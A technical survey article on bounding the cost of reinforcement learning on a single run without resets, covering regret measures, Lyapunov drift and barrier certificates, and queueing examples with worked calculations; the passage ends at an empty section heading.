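# Safety certificates for online reinforcement learning without resets

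## Learning on a single run without resets or a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Its best-known successes came in games, where a program can play any number of rounds and start each one from the same position. Many real systems can't be restarted this way, so a program that reorders stock for a warehouse or steers a robot around a house gets only one run. It has to act before it has learned which actions work well, and each bad action leaves the system in a worse state for the next decision. Control theory, queueing theory and machine learning have each developed ways to bound in advance the harm such a learner's mistakes will cause.

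The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action. Each step also has a cost, or a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state. The learner usually knows which states and actions exist but not the transition probabilities.

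On a run with no end the total cost usually grows without limit, so one common yardstick for a policy is its average cost, the limit as $T$ grows of

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(x_t,u_t)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the action and $c$ the cost. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, consider this often the most suitable objective where stability is at stake, though the limit need not exist. The average ignores any finite stretch of the run. A policy that wastes a fortune on its first day and runs perfectly ever after has the same average cost as one that was perfect from the start.

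Regret keeps that first day on the books. It is the learner's total cost minus that of a reference policy over the same number of steps, where both start from the same state:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(x_t,u_t)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(x^{*}_t,u^{*}_t)\right],\qquad x_1=x^{*}_1.$$

The starred states and actions are those that would have occurred if the reference policy had been run instead. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average cost per step becomes no worse than the reference's in the long run. Researchers call such a learner "no-regret", even though its regret may be large and still growing. The reference is often the optimal policy, but it can be a weaker one.

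### What a reset gives the learner

In an episodic task, the learner acts for a limited time, then something outside it resets the system to a starting state for the next episode. Most of the theory does not count this reset against the learner. A robot that tips over in one episode is upright again at the start of the next, but on a single continuing run it starts its next attempt from the floor. Matni and colleagues compare the two settings to two older engineering traditions: iterative learning control, which repeats a task and improves between repetitions, and adaptive control, which tunes a controller while the plant is running.

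A simulator gives the learner even more. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several forms of access. With a generative model, or global simulator, the learner can pick any state and action and sample what would follow. A local simulator lets it return only to states it has already visited. Another form of access lets it start from a distribution of states spread over the system. What they call "online" reinforcement learning has none of these, but it still draws a fresh initial state for every episode, so a theorem about "online" learning may not cover a single run. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that, with local access, perhaps the greatest difficulty is working out which states are worth revisiting. A learner on a single run must first find a way to get back to them.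 Matni and colleagues also complain that generative models, though easier to analyse, hide the work of navigating from state to state.

Resetting physical equipment usually takes time and effort. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person watches the whole learning process and resets the robot by hand before it gets into a state where it can no longer do the task. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) accounts for the robot time, wear and human attention that each practice attempt involves. It also cites an experiment in which a dexterous robot hand trained for over 60 hours without human resets, because the researchers had chosen tasks that could reset one another.

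Losing resets can also make learning harder, even when nothing is damaged. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran four standard algorithms on five simulated robots without resets, with ten runs of 3 million steps each. They then repeated the runs with a small random chance of a reset at every step (1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000) and compared the final reward rates. For the algorithm SAC, the best of these three reset variants improved the final reward rate by 1,384 percent on a swimming robot and by 201 percent on a humanoid that has to stand up from lying down. On a task of pushing an object to a target, resets made almost no difference for any of the four algorithms. Taking the best of three variants slightly overstates the benefit of resets, but not by enough to explain gaps as large as SAC's.

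The recorded states suggest two separate causes. The humanoid stayed in a small region of poor states that it could have left, and a random reset would have moved it out. The swimmer had the opposite problem. One of its joint angles has no limit and drifted to about −50 radians over the first million steps, so the algorithm kept receiving values it had not seen before. When Wan and colleagues wrapped the angles into a single turn, which leaves the physics unchanged, SAC improved by 1,027 percent without resets. Resets therefore help partly by keeping the learner in a small part of the state space, and other changes can sometimes do the same.

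### States that are hard to leave

Situations that "cannot be reset" vary widely in severity. In the mildest, the learner can always recover by ordinary means and loses only time. *The Transient Cost of Learning in Queueing Systems* (Freund, Lykouris and Weng, 2023) includes a simulated example in which a new job arrives at each step with probability 0.45 and the best available server finishes its current job with probability 0.55. If a learner facing these rates experiments with a server of rate 0.35, the queue grows by about one job every ten steps. Once the learner settles on the best server, the queue shrinks at the same pace, so a backlog of 100 jobs takes roughly 1,000 steps to clear, and jobs that arrive in the meantime wait longer.

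In a system with finitely many states, the diameter $D$ measures how long it can take to get back to a state. It is the expected travel time from one state to another under the quickest policy, for the pair of states where that time is longest. If $D$ is finite, the MDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states some policy leads from one to the other. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, point out that without resets, proving that a learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$ requires some structural assumption of this kind. They also cite a lower bound showing that worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{DSAT}$, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, so a tenfold increase in $D$ raises the bound about threefold.

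Bounds in terms of the diameter $D$ are useless for a queue with no cap on its length. Its diameter is infinite because a longer backlog always takes longer to clear, even though the learner can escape from every state. One remedy is to use a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative function of the state that measures how far the system is from where it should be. The bound can then depend on how far the learner strays instead of on the worst possible state.

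An unstable machine is more dangerous. If a device's tilt doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it properly, a deviation of 1 becomes 1,024 after ten steps. Some policy can bring the device back, but the learner may not have found it yet, and the tilt grows while it searches. For linear systems, *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) distinguishes running a suboptimal stabilising controller, which raises the cost linearly, from having no stabilising controller, which raises it exponentially.

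The blow-up also depends on how many directions the learner has to explore. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024) report in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* that the state in earlier methods grows to the order of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Their algorithm explores only the $k$ unstable directions and stabilises the system before the state reaches $2^{O(k\log n)}$. This bound is much smaller when few directions are unstable, but it is no improvement when most of them are. In the linear model, the right controller can correct a deviation of any size, but a real motor has limited force and can't stop the device from falling over once it tilts past some angle.

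Without resets, a learner may fall into a trap, a state or set of states that it cannot leave under any policy and in which the attainable reward is lower. Wan and colleagues give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up again after falling. Nguyen and Cheng mention an arm that knocks the block it was meant to stack off the table, or smashes itself into the table. An MDP that may contain separate regions with no way back between them, including traps, is called multichain. Exploration is risky in such an MDP because a learner with no prior knowledge and no help cannot tell whether an untried action leads to a trap or to something better than anything it has seen.

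Whether a robot can recover from a mishap depends on the whole model, including the available actions, and not on the mishap alone. To build a test without resets, Wan and colleagues took a four-legged robot that could not right itself after flipping over and widened the range of its leg joints so that it could. Letting the robot call someone to pick it up has a similar effect, but takes up that person's time.

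### Three ways to count the cost

Cumulative regret, the most common measure in the learning literature, adds all of a learner's mistakes into one total. Matni and colleagues warn that it therefore cannot separate a few severe mistakes from many small ones. They cite a result for finite MDPs showing that an algorithm with optimal regret may still make infinitely many mistakes of the worst possible size, provided they become rare enough.

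If the worst period matters more than the sum, the natural quantity is the largest temporary rise in cost. Freund and colleagues define it for a queue. Let $Q(t,\pi)$ be the queue length at step $t$ under the learner and $Q(t,\pi^{*})$ the length under the optimal policy, with both queues empty at the start. The transient cost of learning is

$$\max_{T\ge 1}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[Q(t,\pi)-Q(t,\pi^{*})\right].$$

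This measure is the largest value that the learner's excess average queue length reaches at any time. In the paper's simulation, two learning rules, UCB and Q-UCB, are indistinguishable in the long run, so comparing only long-run queue lengths would miss that UCB lets the queue build up less in the early periods.

In an environment with traps, the learner also risks catastrophe, an error that nothing later can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff of each round as the chance of getting through that round safely, and the learner aims to maximise the product of these chances. Because the chances multiply, a learner that is safe with probability 0.999 at every step gets through 1,000 steps unharmed about 37 percent of the time, and through 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. Surviving a million steps with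 probability 0.99 requires a risk per step of about one in a hundred million.

A hypothetical machine shows how much the measures can differ. Under the reference policy, it costs 1 unit per step to run. A cautious learner adds 0.01 units to the cost of every step forever. A learner with a rough start adds 100 units at each of the first 50 steps and nothing afterwards. A gambling learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the machine with its first action, which adds 1 unit to the cost of every later step. Otherwise, it matches the reference policy exactly. The results after a million steps are as follows.

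| Learner | Expected regret | Worst rise in expected average cost | Probability of a wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rough start | 5,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Gambler | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The gambler scores best on regret and on the worst rise, even though it is the only learner that can destroy the machine. This is because taking an expectation divides the loss from a rare disaster by a thousand. The gambler's regret does eventually exceed the rough starter's, but that may not help someone who owns a single machine. After ten million steps, regret is 10,000 for the gambler, 100,000 for the cautious learner, and still 5,000 for the rough starter.

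The meaning of regret also depends on whether the learner and the reference are compared on separate runs from the same starting state. Some papers instead compare the learner, at each step, with the best that any policy could achieve from the learner's current state. Suppose the learner's first action leads into a trap where every reward is 0, while the reference would have collected 1 at every step. If regret is measured on separate runs, the learner's regret after $T$ steps is $T$. If it is measured along the learner's own path, the learner loses 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, since no policy could do better from inside the trap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that the second measure counts the trapped learner as a success, and that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.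 They compare separate runs from a common starting state, and their reference is a mentor, an outside supervisor who, when asked, shows which action it would take.

Zamir and colleagues defend the own-path measure because it allows bounds that grow more slowly than $T$ with no assumption about which states connect to which, and because it can also help control ordinary regret where the states do connect. Nguyen and Cheng also begin each comparison from the state the learner has reached, but they require every bad absorbing state to trigger a reset and count the resets separately, so that a learner cannot score well by getting stuck in one. For a system that may contain traps, an own-path bound without a separate count of this kind is weak evidence of safety.

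A certificate is a checkable inequality that implies a bound on how the system behaves. The best-known example is the drift condition, which requires a Lyapunov function to decrease on average by a stated amount outside a small set of states. Such an inequality normally applies to one fixed policy, but a learner keeps changing its policy, sometimes to one that nobody has checked. When does a certificate bound the cost of learning on a single run, and which of the three costs does it bound? What guarantee remains when no one can supply a certificate?

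## What a drift condition proves and what it does not

Consider a queue that gains one job with probability 0.15 at each step, loses one with probability 0.35 and otherwise stays the same. When empty, it can only grow or stay empty. At every other length, the expected change is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.2 jobs per step. The queue has no maximum length and its diameter is infinite, but this downward drift still bounds how long the queue takes to empty and how much waiting it causes before then.

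Under a fixed policy, the state of an MDP forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Let $V$ be a nonnegative function of the state. The Foster-Lyapunov condition asks for a finite set of states $S$ and constants $\varepsilon>0$ and $b<\infty$ such that, for every state $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x\right]\le V(x)-\varepsilon+b\,\mathbf{1}_S(x),$$

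where $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ equals 1 if $x$ lies in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Outside $S$, then, $V$ has to fall by at least $\varepsilon$ on average. Inside $S$ it may rise, but by no more than $b-\varepsilon$. The queue satisfies the condition with $V(x)=x$, $S=\{0\}$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $b=0.35$.

Foster's theorem connects this inequality to stability. *Markov Models* (2007), an appendix to the textbook *Control Techniques for Complex Networks*, states it for chains that can reach some fixed state from everywhere. Such a chain has a function $V$ of this kind exactly when it has a stationary distribution, a distribution over states that a step leaves unchanged. Every stable policy therefore has a Lyapunov function. The appendix constructs one as the expected total cost that the chain incurs before it reaches the fixed state. With a cost of 1 per step, this is essentially the expected time to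 get there.

The construction is of little use to a learner, because computing that expectation requires the transition probabilities. In practice people guess a simple $V$ and check the inequality, which for some systems they can do without knowing the rates. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) gives the example of a server that always works on the longest queue currently connected to it. A drift argument shows that this rule stabilises the backlog whenever any rule could, even though it uses neither the arrival rates nor the quality of the connections.

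### From the inequality to a return time

The proof is a sum. Replace the constant $\varepsilon$ with a nonnegative function $f(x)$, so that $V$ may fall faster in some states than in others:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x\right]\le V(x)-f(x)+b\,\mathbf{1}_S(x).$$

Taking expectations over the state at step $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1})]\le \mathbb{E}[V(x_t)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)]+b\,\Pr(x_t\in S).$$

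Now add these inequalities for $t=0,\dots,T-1$. Each intermediate value of $\mathbb{E}[V]$ appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves only the values at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)]\le V(x_0)-\mathbb{E}[V(x_T)]+b\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(x_t\in S).$$

Since $V$ is never negative, dropping $\mathbb{E}[V(x_T)]$ can only make the right-hand side larger:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)]\le V(x_0)+b\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(x_t\in S)\le V(x_0)+bT.$$

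The sum may also stop at a random time, as long as the decision to stop depends only on what has happened so far. *Markov Models* calls the general result the Comparison Theorem. Its proof stops the process at a cutoff early enough to keep every quantity finite, then lets the cutoff grow.

For a return time, start outside $S$ and stop at $\tau$, the first step at which the chain is in $S$. Before $\tau$ the term with $b$ is zero, and $f$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]\le V(x_0)$. In the queue this becomes

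$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\le\frac{x_0}{0.2}=5x_0.$$

A queue of 20 jobs therefore takes at most 100 steps on average to empty. The bound is exact here because the drift is exactly −0.2 at every nonempty length and $V$ is zero when the queue empties.

The proof depends on $V$ being nonnegative. Suppose a queue grows by 0.2 jobs per step on average, and let $V(x)=-x$, where $x$ is the queue length. Then $V$ falls by 0.2 per step on average, yet the queue grows without bound. A nonnegative $V$ can't keep falling forever, so the chain has to enter $S$. Glynn and Zeevi show in *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes* that nonnegativity is also enough to bound the long-run average, without separately checking that $V$ has a finite long-run mean.

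The choice of $S$ also matters, because the return-time bound holds for any $S$, including one that contains a trap. For example, a policy that walks a robot steadily into a pit satisfies a drift condition if $V$ is the distance to the pit. Foster's theorem still applies, since the robot reaches a fixed state from everywhere. A separate check is therefore needed to show that $S$ is a good place to be.

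### From time to cost

The function $V(x)=x$ bounds the time to empty but says nothing useful about the number of jobs waiting, because its rate of decrease is the same at length 2 as at length 200. To bound a cost, $V$ has to fall by at least that cost. For the queue, the square of the length works. At every nonempty length,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2-x_t^2\mid x_t=x]=0.15(2x+1)+0.35(-2x+1)=-0.4x+0.5,$$

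and at length 0 the expected change is 0.15, which is below 0.5. Multiplying by 2.5 gives $V(x)=2.5x^2$, whose expected change is at most $-x+1.25$ in every state. Summing as before,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[x_t]\le 2.5\,x_0^2+1.25\,T.$$

Dividing by $T$ and letting $T$ grow shows that the long-run mean queue length is at most 1.25. The true value is 0.75. The bound is loose because the calculation uses 0.5 at every length, while the correct figure for an empty queue is 0.15. Glynn and Zeevi prove both kinds of bound, finite-time and long-run, for much more general processes. Their finite-time bound applies from any starting state, which is what matters on a single run.

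The term $2.5x_0^2$ accounts for the extra waiting caused by a bad starting position. If an experiment has driven the queue to 20 jobs, this term is 1,000 job-steps, where one job-step is one job waiting for one step. It is added to an allowance of 1.25 per step, so it is not quite the difference between this queue and one that started empty, which is 1,050 job-steps over an unlimited run. Both figures grow roughly with the square of the starting queue length, because a longer queue has more jobs waiting and takes longer to clear.

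| Starting length | Expected steps to empty | Price of the start, $2.5x_0^2$ | Expected job-steps until empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 62.5 | 93.75 |
| 10 | 50 | 250 | 312.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,125 |
| 40 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,250 |

The bound applies only once the certified policy takes over, so it does not limit how far an uncertified experiment can push the queue beforehand. Under the square law, one excursion to 40 counts as much as four to 20 or sixteen to 10.

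In work on queueing networks, "strong stability" often means that the long-run average backlog is finite. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, derive it from a drift condition in which $f$ is 1 plus the total backlog. They want this guarantee because a neural network trained on one run can enter what they call an extrapolation loop, in which it acts badly at an unfamiliar backlog and the backlog then grows into a region even less like its training data. The drift inequality is more informative than strong stability because it gives a numerical bound on the average, whereas a finite average could be ten jobs or ten million.

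### Geometric drift and the chance of a long delay

A mean of 100 steps does not exclude a small chance of 10,000, and an operator with only one machine may care about that chance. A stronger condition controls it. Geometric drift requires $V\ge 1$ to fall by a fixed fraction outside $S$. For some $\lambda<1$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\le\lambda V(x)+b\,\mathbf{1}_S(x).$$

For the queue, take $V(x)=1.5^x$. At a nonempty length, the expected value after one step is the current value multiplied by

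$$0.5+0.15\times1.5+\frac{0.35}{1.5}=\frac{23}{24},$$

so $V$ loses a twenty-fourth of its value per step on average. Multiplying $V(x_t)$ by $(24/23)^t$ cancels the loss, and the product does not rise on average before the queue empties. Since $V$ equals 1 at length 0, this gives $\mathbb{E}[(24/23)^{\tau}]\le1.5^{x_0}$. A nonnegative quantity with mean $m$ reaches the value $a$ with probability at most $m/a$, and therefore

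$$\Pr(\tau\ge n)\le 1.5^{x_0}\left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^n.$$

If the queue starts at length 20, the chance that it takes more than 300 steps to empty is below 1 in 100, and the chance that it takes more than 400 is below 1 in 7,000. Using only the mean emptying time of 100 steps, we could bound these chances only by 1 in 3 and 1 in 4.

*Yet Another Quantitative Harris Theorem* (2023) includes an explicit bound of this kind that also covers chains starting inside $S$. The converse also holds, so geometric drift is equivalent to the return time having a finite exponential moment, a known result restated in *State-dependent Foster-Lyapunov criteria for subgeometric convergence of Markov chains* (2009).

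For many queues, geometric drift requires little beyond Foster's condition. *Markov Models* proves that if $V$ satisfies Foster's condition and changes by a bounded amount between neighbouring states, and the chain very rarely makes large jumps, then $e^{aV}$ satisfies geometric drift for some small $a>0$. The function $1.5^x$ is an example, since it is the exponential of a multiple of $x$. A system in which a thousand jobs occasionally arrive at once may fail the condition on jumps, and then the tail of the return time can be much heavier than one would expect from its mean.

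### Coming back is not the same as staying away

Suppose the queue has to stay below 20 jobs because the twentieth would overflow a tank. How likely is that overflow? A barrier certificate answers this with a different inequality. It is a nonnegative function $B$ that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and does not rise on average anywhere else:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\le B(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ outside the unsafe set.}$$

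A random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. Let $\sigma$ be the first step at which the system is unsafe, and freeze the process at that moment. The expected value of $B$ after $n$ steps is still at most $B(x_0)$. On every run that has become unsafe by then, the frozen value is at least 1. Hence

$$\Pr(\sigma\le n)\le \mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{\min(\sigma,n)})\right]\le B(x_0).$$

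The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound holds for an unlimited run. This bound is Ville's inequality, which *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses in the same way.

For the queue, the natural choice is $B(x)=(7/3)^{x-20}$, which equals 1 at length 20. At any nonempty length its expected value after one step is exactly its current value, since

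$$0.5+0.15\times\frac73+0.35\times\frac37=0.5+0.35+0.15=1.$$

If the queue starts with 5 jobs, the chance that it reaches 20 before it empties is at most $(3/7)^{15}$, about 3 in a million.

Over unlimited time, however, the queue is certain to reach 20. Each time it empties, there is a positive chance, however small, that it will reach 20 before it empties again. The drift condition that makes the queue stable also ensures that it empties infinitely often, so it eventually reaches 20. Starting from an empty queue, this takes about 200 million steps on average, or a little over six years at one step per second.

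The barrier inequality fails only at length 0, where the queue can't shrink and $B$ rises by 20 percent on average. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) requires the supermartingale condition at every state outside the unsafe set, including the empty queue. No other choice of $B$ would fix this, because the starting value of any function that satisfied the condition everywhere below 20 would be an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching 20. That probability is 1, so the starting value would be at least 1 and the certificate would be worthless.

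For a run of limited length, *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) allows $B$ to rise by up to a constant $c$ at each step. If $B$ starts at $\gamma$ or below, the chance of reaching the unsafe set within $T$ steps is at most $\gamma+cT$. In the queue, $c$ is a fifth of $(3/7)^{20}$, or about 9 in a billion. Starting from 5 jobs, the chance of an overflow within a million steps is below 1 percent. After about 114 million steps, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A bound over a limited time may be enough for an engineer who replaces the tank every year, but if a loss can't be repaired, the time horizon is as important as the bound.

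A proof can also combine return and avoidance. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) study a random walk that steps up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and stops for good if it reaches 0. They want a lower bound on the chance that it stops when started from 10. One function, the barrier, bounds the chance that the walk ever reaches 50. A second function, the distance from the walk to 50, falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the walk can't stay between 0 and 50 forever. It must therefore stop at 0 unless it reaches 50 first, which gives a lower bound of about 0.62. The true probability is about 0.67, and replacing 50 with a higher level brings the bound closer to it. The proof needs both functions because the barrier doesn't rule out the walk staying between 0 and 50 forever, and the drift condition doesn't limit the chance that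 it reaches 50 first.

### When one Lyapunov function covers every policy

The drift inequality depends on the policy, because its expectation is over the next state, which depends on the action. If the server in the example instead finished a job with probability 0.10, the queue would grow by 0.05 jobs per step, and $V(x)=x$ would no longer be a certificate. A learner changes its policy, so it cannot rely on the certificate of the policy it started with.

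It can rely on a certificate that all its candidate policies share. Suppose the same $V$, $f$, $b$ and $S$ satisfy the inequality for every policy $\pi$ in a set $\Pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\le V(x)-f(x)+b\,\mathbf{1}_S(x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and all }\pi\in\Pi.$$

At each step the learner picks some policy $\pi_t$ from $\Pi$, using anything it has seen so far and any coin flips of its own. Let $H_t$ stand for all of this information, including the choice of $\pi_t$. Given $H_t$, both the current state and the policy are fixed, and so

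$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1})\mid H_t]\le V(x_t)-f(x_t)+b\,\mathbf{1}_S(x_t).$$

This is the same inequality as before, with the history in place of the state. Taking expectations and summing makes the intermediate terms cancel exactly as they did for one policy, because $V$ never changes. The result is again

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)]\le V(x_0)+bT.$$

The return-time bound still holds, by the same argument, if the learner switches policies at every step, or in the most harmful order an adversary could devise, as long as it chooses each policy before seeing the next arrival. The states no longer form a Markov chain, since the choice of policy can depend on the distant past, and they may have no stationary distribution, but the proof requires neither property.

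The candidates need not be equally good. If they share $V$ but differ in how fast they reduce it, the weakest decrease and the largest $b$ cover them all, although with infinitely many candidates the decrease must not shrink towards zero. Suppose that one server in the example finishes a job with probability 0.35 and another with probability 0.25, and the learner does not know which is which. The squared length has an expected change of at most $-0.2x+0.4$ under either of them. Whatever the learner does,

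$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[x_t]\le5x_0^2+2T.$$

If the queue starts empty, its expected average length over any period beginning at the start is at most 2. This also limits the temporary extra queueing caused by learning. The bound can be proved without knowing which server is faster, as long as we know that a job arrives with probability 0.15 and that each server finishes one with probability at least 0.25.

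A learner can satisfy the same bound and still perform poorly. One that always uses the slow server satisfies the inequality, but its mean queue length is 1.5 instead of 0.75, so its regret grows by about 0.75 per step. Proving that regret grows more slowly than $T$ requires a separate argument that the learner finds the better server.

Policies close to a certified one may share its Lyapunov function. Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a stable policy with geometric drift and ask how far a learning algorithm may move from it. They measure the difference between two transition matrices $P$ and $P'$ by

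$$\|P'-P\|_V=\sup_x\frac{1}{V(x)}\sum_y|P'(x,y)-P(x,y)|\,V(y),$$

which gives extra weight to transitions into states with a large $V$. They multiply the difference between the matrices by a further matrix that adds up the effects of a deviation over all later steps, and they prove that the new policy is stable if the norm of the product is below 1.

A simpler version of the idea gives many policies a shared certificate. If $\|P'-P\|_V\le\delta$, the definition implies that the new policy satisfies geometric drift with $\lambda+\delta$ in place of $\lambda$. The same $V$ therefore certifies every policy with $\delta$ below $1-\lambda$, and the learner can switch among them at will. In the queue with $V(x)=1.5^x$, the margin $1-\lambda$ is 1/24, which covers only servers that finish a job with probability between 0.325 and 0.375. Checking the drift of $1.5^x$ directly covers every probability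 above 0.225, and the queue is stable for any above 0.15. The norm is this conservative because it counts every change as harmful, including those that shorten the queue.

The supremum is also hard to bound for a learner on a single run, because it is taken over all states, including backlogs the learner has never seen. A neural network that behaves well on short queues may differ greatly from the certified policy on long ones. Dai and Gluzman show that the difference is small if the two policies choose each action with nearly the same probability in every state. The algorithm they test, proximal policy optimization, discourages large changes in these probabilities, but only at the states it has sampled. The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep updates small, but it does not certify each update the algorithm makes.

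The shared-function argument also requires $V$ to fall after a single step. *State-Dependent Criteria for Convergence of Markov Chains* (Meyn and Tweedie, 1994) extends the theory to chains in which $V$ falls only after several steps, with the number depending on the starting state. This makes it easier to find a $V$ for one policy, but $V$ can rise before it falls, and a learner that switches policies partway through may get the rise without the fall. To keep the guarantee, the learner would have to hold each policy for the full number of steps.

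### Separate Lyapunov functions

Every stable policy has a Lyapunov function of its own, so it is tempting to conclude that switching among stable policies is safe. The sum shows why this does not follow. Suppose policy $k$ has its own function $V_k$, and the learner switches from policy $k$ to policy $k+1$ at time $t_k$. Within each stretch the terms cancel, but at each switch they do not:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)]\le V_1(x_0)+bT+\sum_k\mathbb{E}\left[V_{k+1}(x_{t_k})-V_k(x_{t_k})\right].$$

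The last sum can be very large. Take two queues with lengths $x$ and $y$, and let $V_1=x+3y$ and $V_2=3x+y$. Start with lengths 0 and 10, where $V_1$ is 30. Under the first policy the lengths become 20 and 0, so $V_1$ falls to 20 but $V_2$ rises to 60. Under the second policy the lengths then become 0 and 40, and $V_2$ falls to 40. Each function fell by a third while its own policy was running, yet the total number of jobs quadrupled. Separate drift conditions do not rule out this pattern, and some pairs of stable policies have an unstable mixture.

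Barrier certificates have the same problem. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses the term "common barrier certificate" for a single function that works in every mode of a system, and notes that such a function is often infeasible to find or gives overly cautious bounds. Its alternative, one function per mode, comes with restrictions on how the system may switch.

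Restricting switches between policies can also keep a learner stable. Liu and colleagues assume one Lyapunov function for a known stable policy and another for the policy they want to learn. Their algorithm uses the learned policy while the backlog is below a threshold and the known one while it is above. As the threshold rises, the chance of passing it under the learned policy shrinks exponentially, while the expected penalty for each trip beyond it grows only polynomially, so their product tends to zero. But the policy they want to learn is the optimal one for a version of the network with limited buffers. The learner has yet to find that policy, so nobody can check its drift before learning begins.

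## Bounds on the cost of learning in queues and other infinite-state systems

A learner usually can't certify a better policy until it has found one. It can still limit how much performance it loses while searching if it has something stable to return to and does not leave it too often. Most bounds for queues follow this pattern, but they differ greatly in what the learner must know at the start.

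### Counting excursions

Take again the queue that gains a job with probability 0.15 at each step and loses one with probability 0.35, and call the server behind the second figure the trusted server. Under it, the long-run mean length is 0.75. Let $g(x)=2.5x(x+1)$. At every length, including 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]=g(x)-x+0.75.$$

Because this holds with equality, $g(x)$ is exactly the extra waiting, in job-steps, caused by starting with a queue of length $x$ instead of an empty one.

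Suppose the learner leaves the trusted server $N$ times in the first $T$ steps to try something else, and its $i$-th excursion runs from step $s_i$ to step $e_i$. The equation holds at every step outside the excursions. Adding up those steps cancels $g$ everywhere except at the ends of the run and of each excursion:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x_t\right]-0.75\,T=g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}[g(x_T)]+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=s_i}^{e_i-1}(x_t-0.75)+g(x_{e_i})-g(x_{s_i})\right)\right].$$

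The inner bracket is the full cost of one excursion, which is the waiting during the excursion plus the cost of clearing the backlog it leaves. If the expected cost of every excursion is at most $C$, whatever happened before it, the learner's total excess over the trusted server is at most $g(x_0)+C\,\mathbb{E}[N]$.

To compete with the optimal policy, the learner also has to replace the trusted policy with better ones as it finds them. Between excursions it then loses something by running a stable policy that is not yet the best. This loss is the ordinary statistical regret that researchers study in bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. Put together, the template is

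$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\;\lesssim\;C\cdot\mathbb{E}[N(T)]+\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{statistical}}(T).$$

Suppose each experiment lasts at most 100 steps and stops early if the queue reaches 10 jobs. Each experiment adds at most 1,000 job-steps while it runs and $g(10)=275$ afterwards, so $C$ is 1,275. A learner that runs $10\ln T$ experiments runs 138 in a million steps, which adds at most 0.18 jobs to the average queue. One that runs $\sqrt{T}$ experiments adds at most 1.3 jobs. After 100 million steps, these bounds fall to 0.002 and 0.13. If the learner instead runs an experiment every thousand steps indefinitely, the bound stays at 1.3 jobs.

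The stopping rule matters as much as the number of experimental steps. With a server that never finishes a job, one experiment of 1,000 steps leaves a backlog that takes about 57,000 job-steps to clear. Ten experiments of 100 steps, each starting from an empty queue, leave backlogs that take about 6,300 job-steps in total to clear.

### A known policy as a guard

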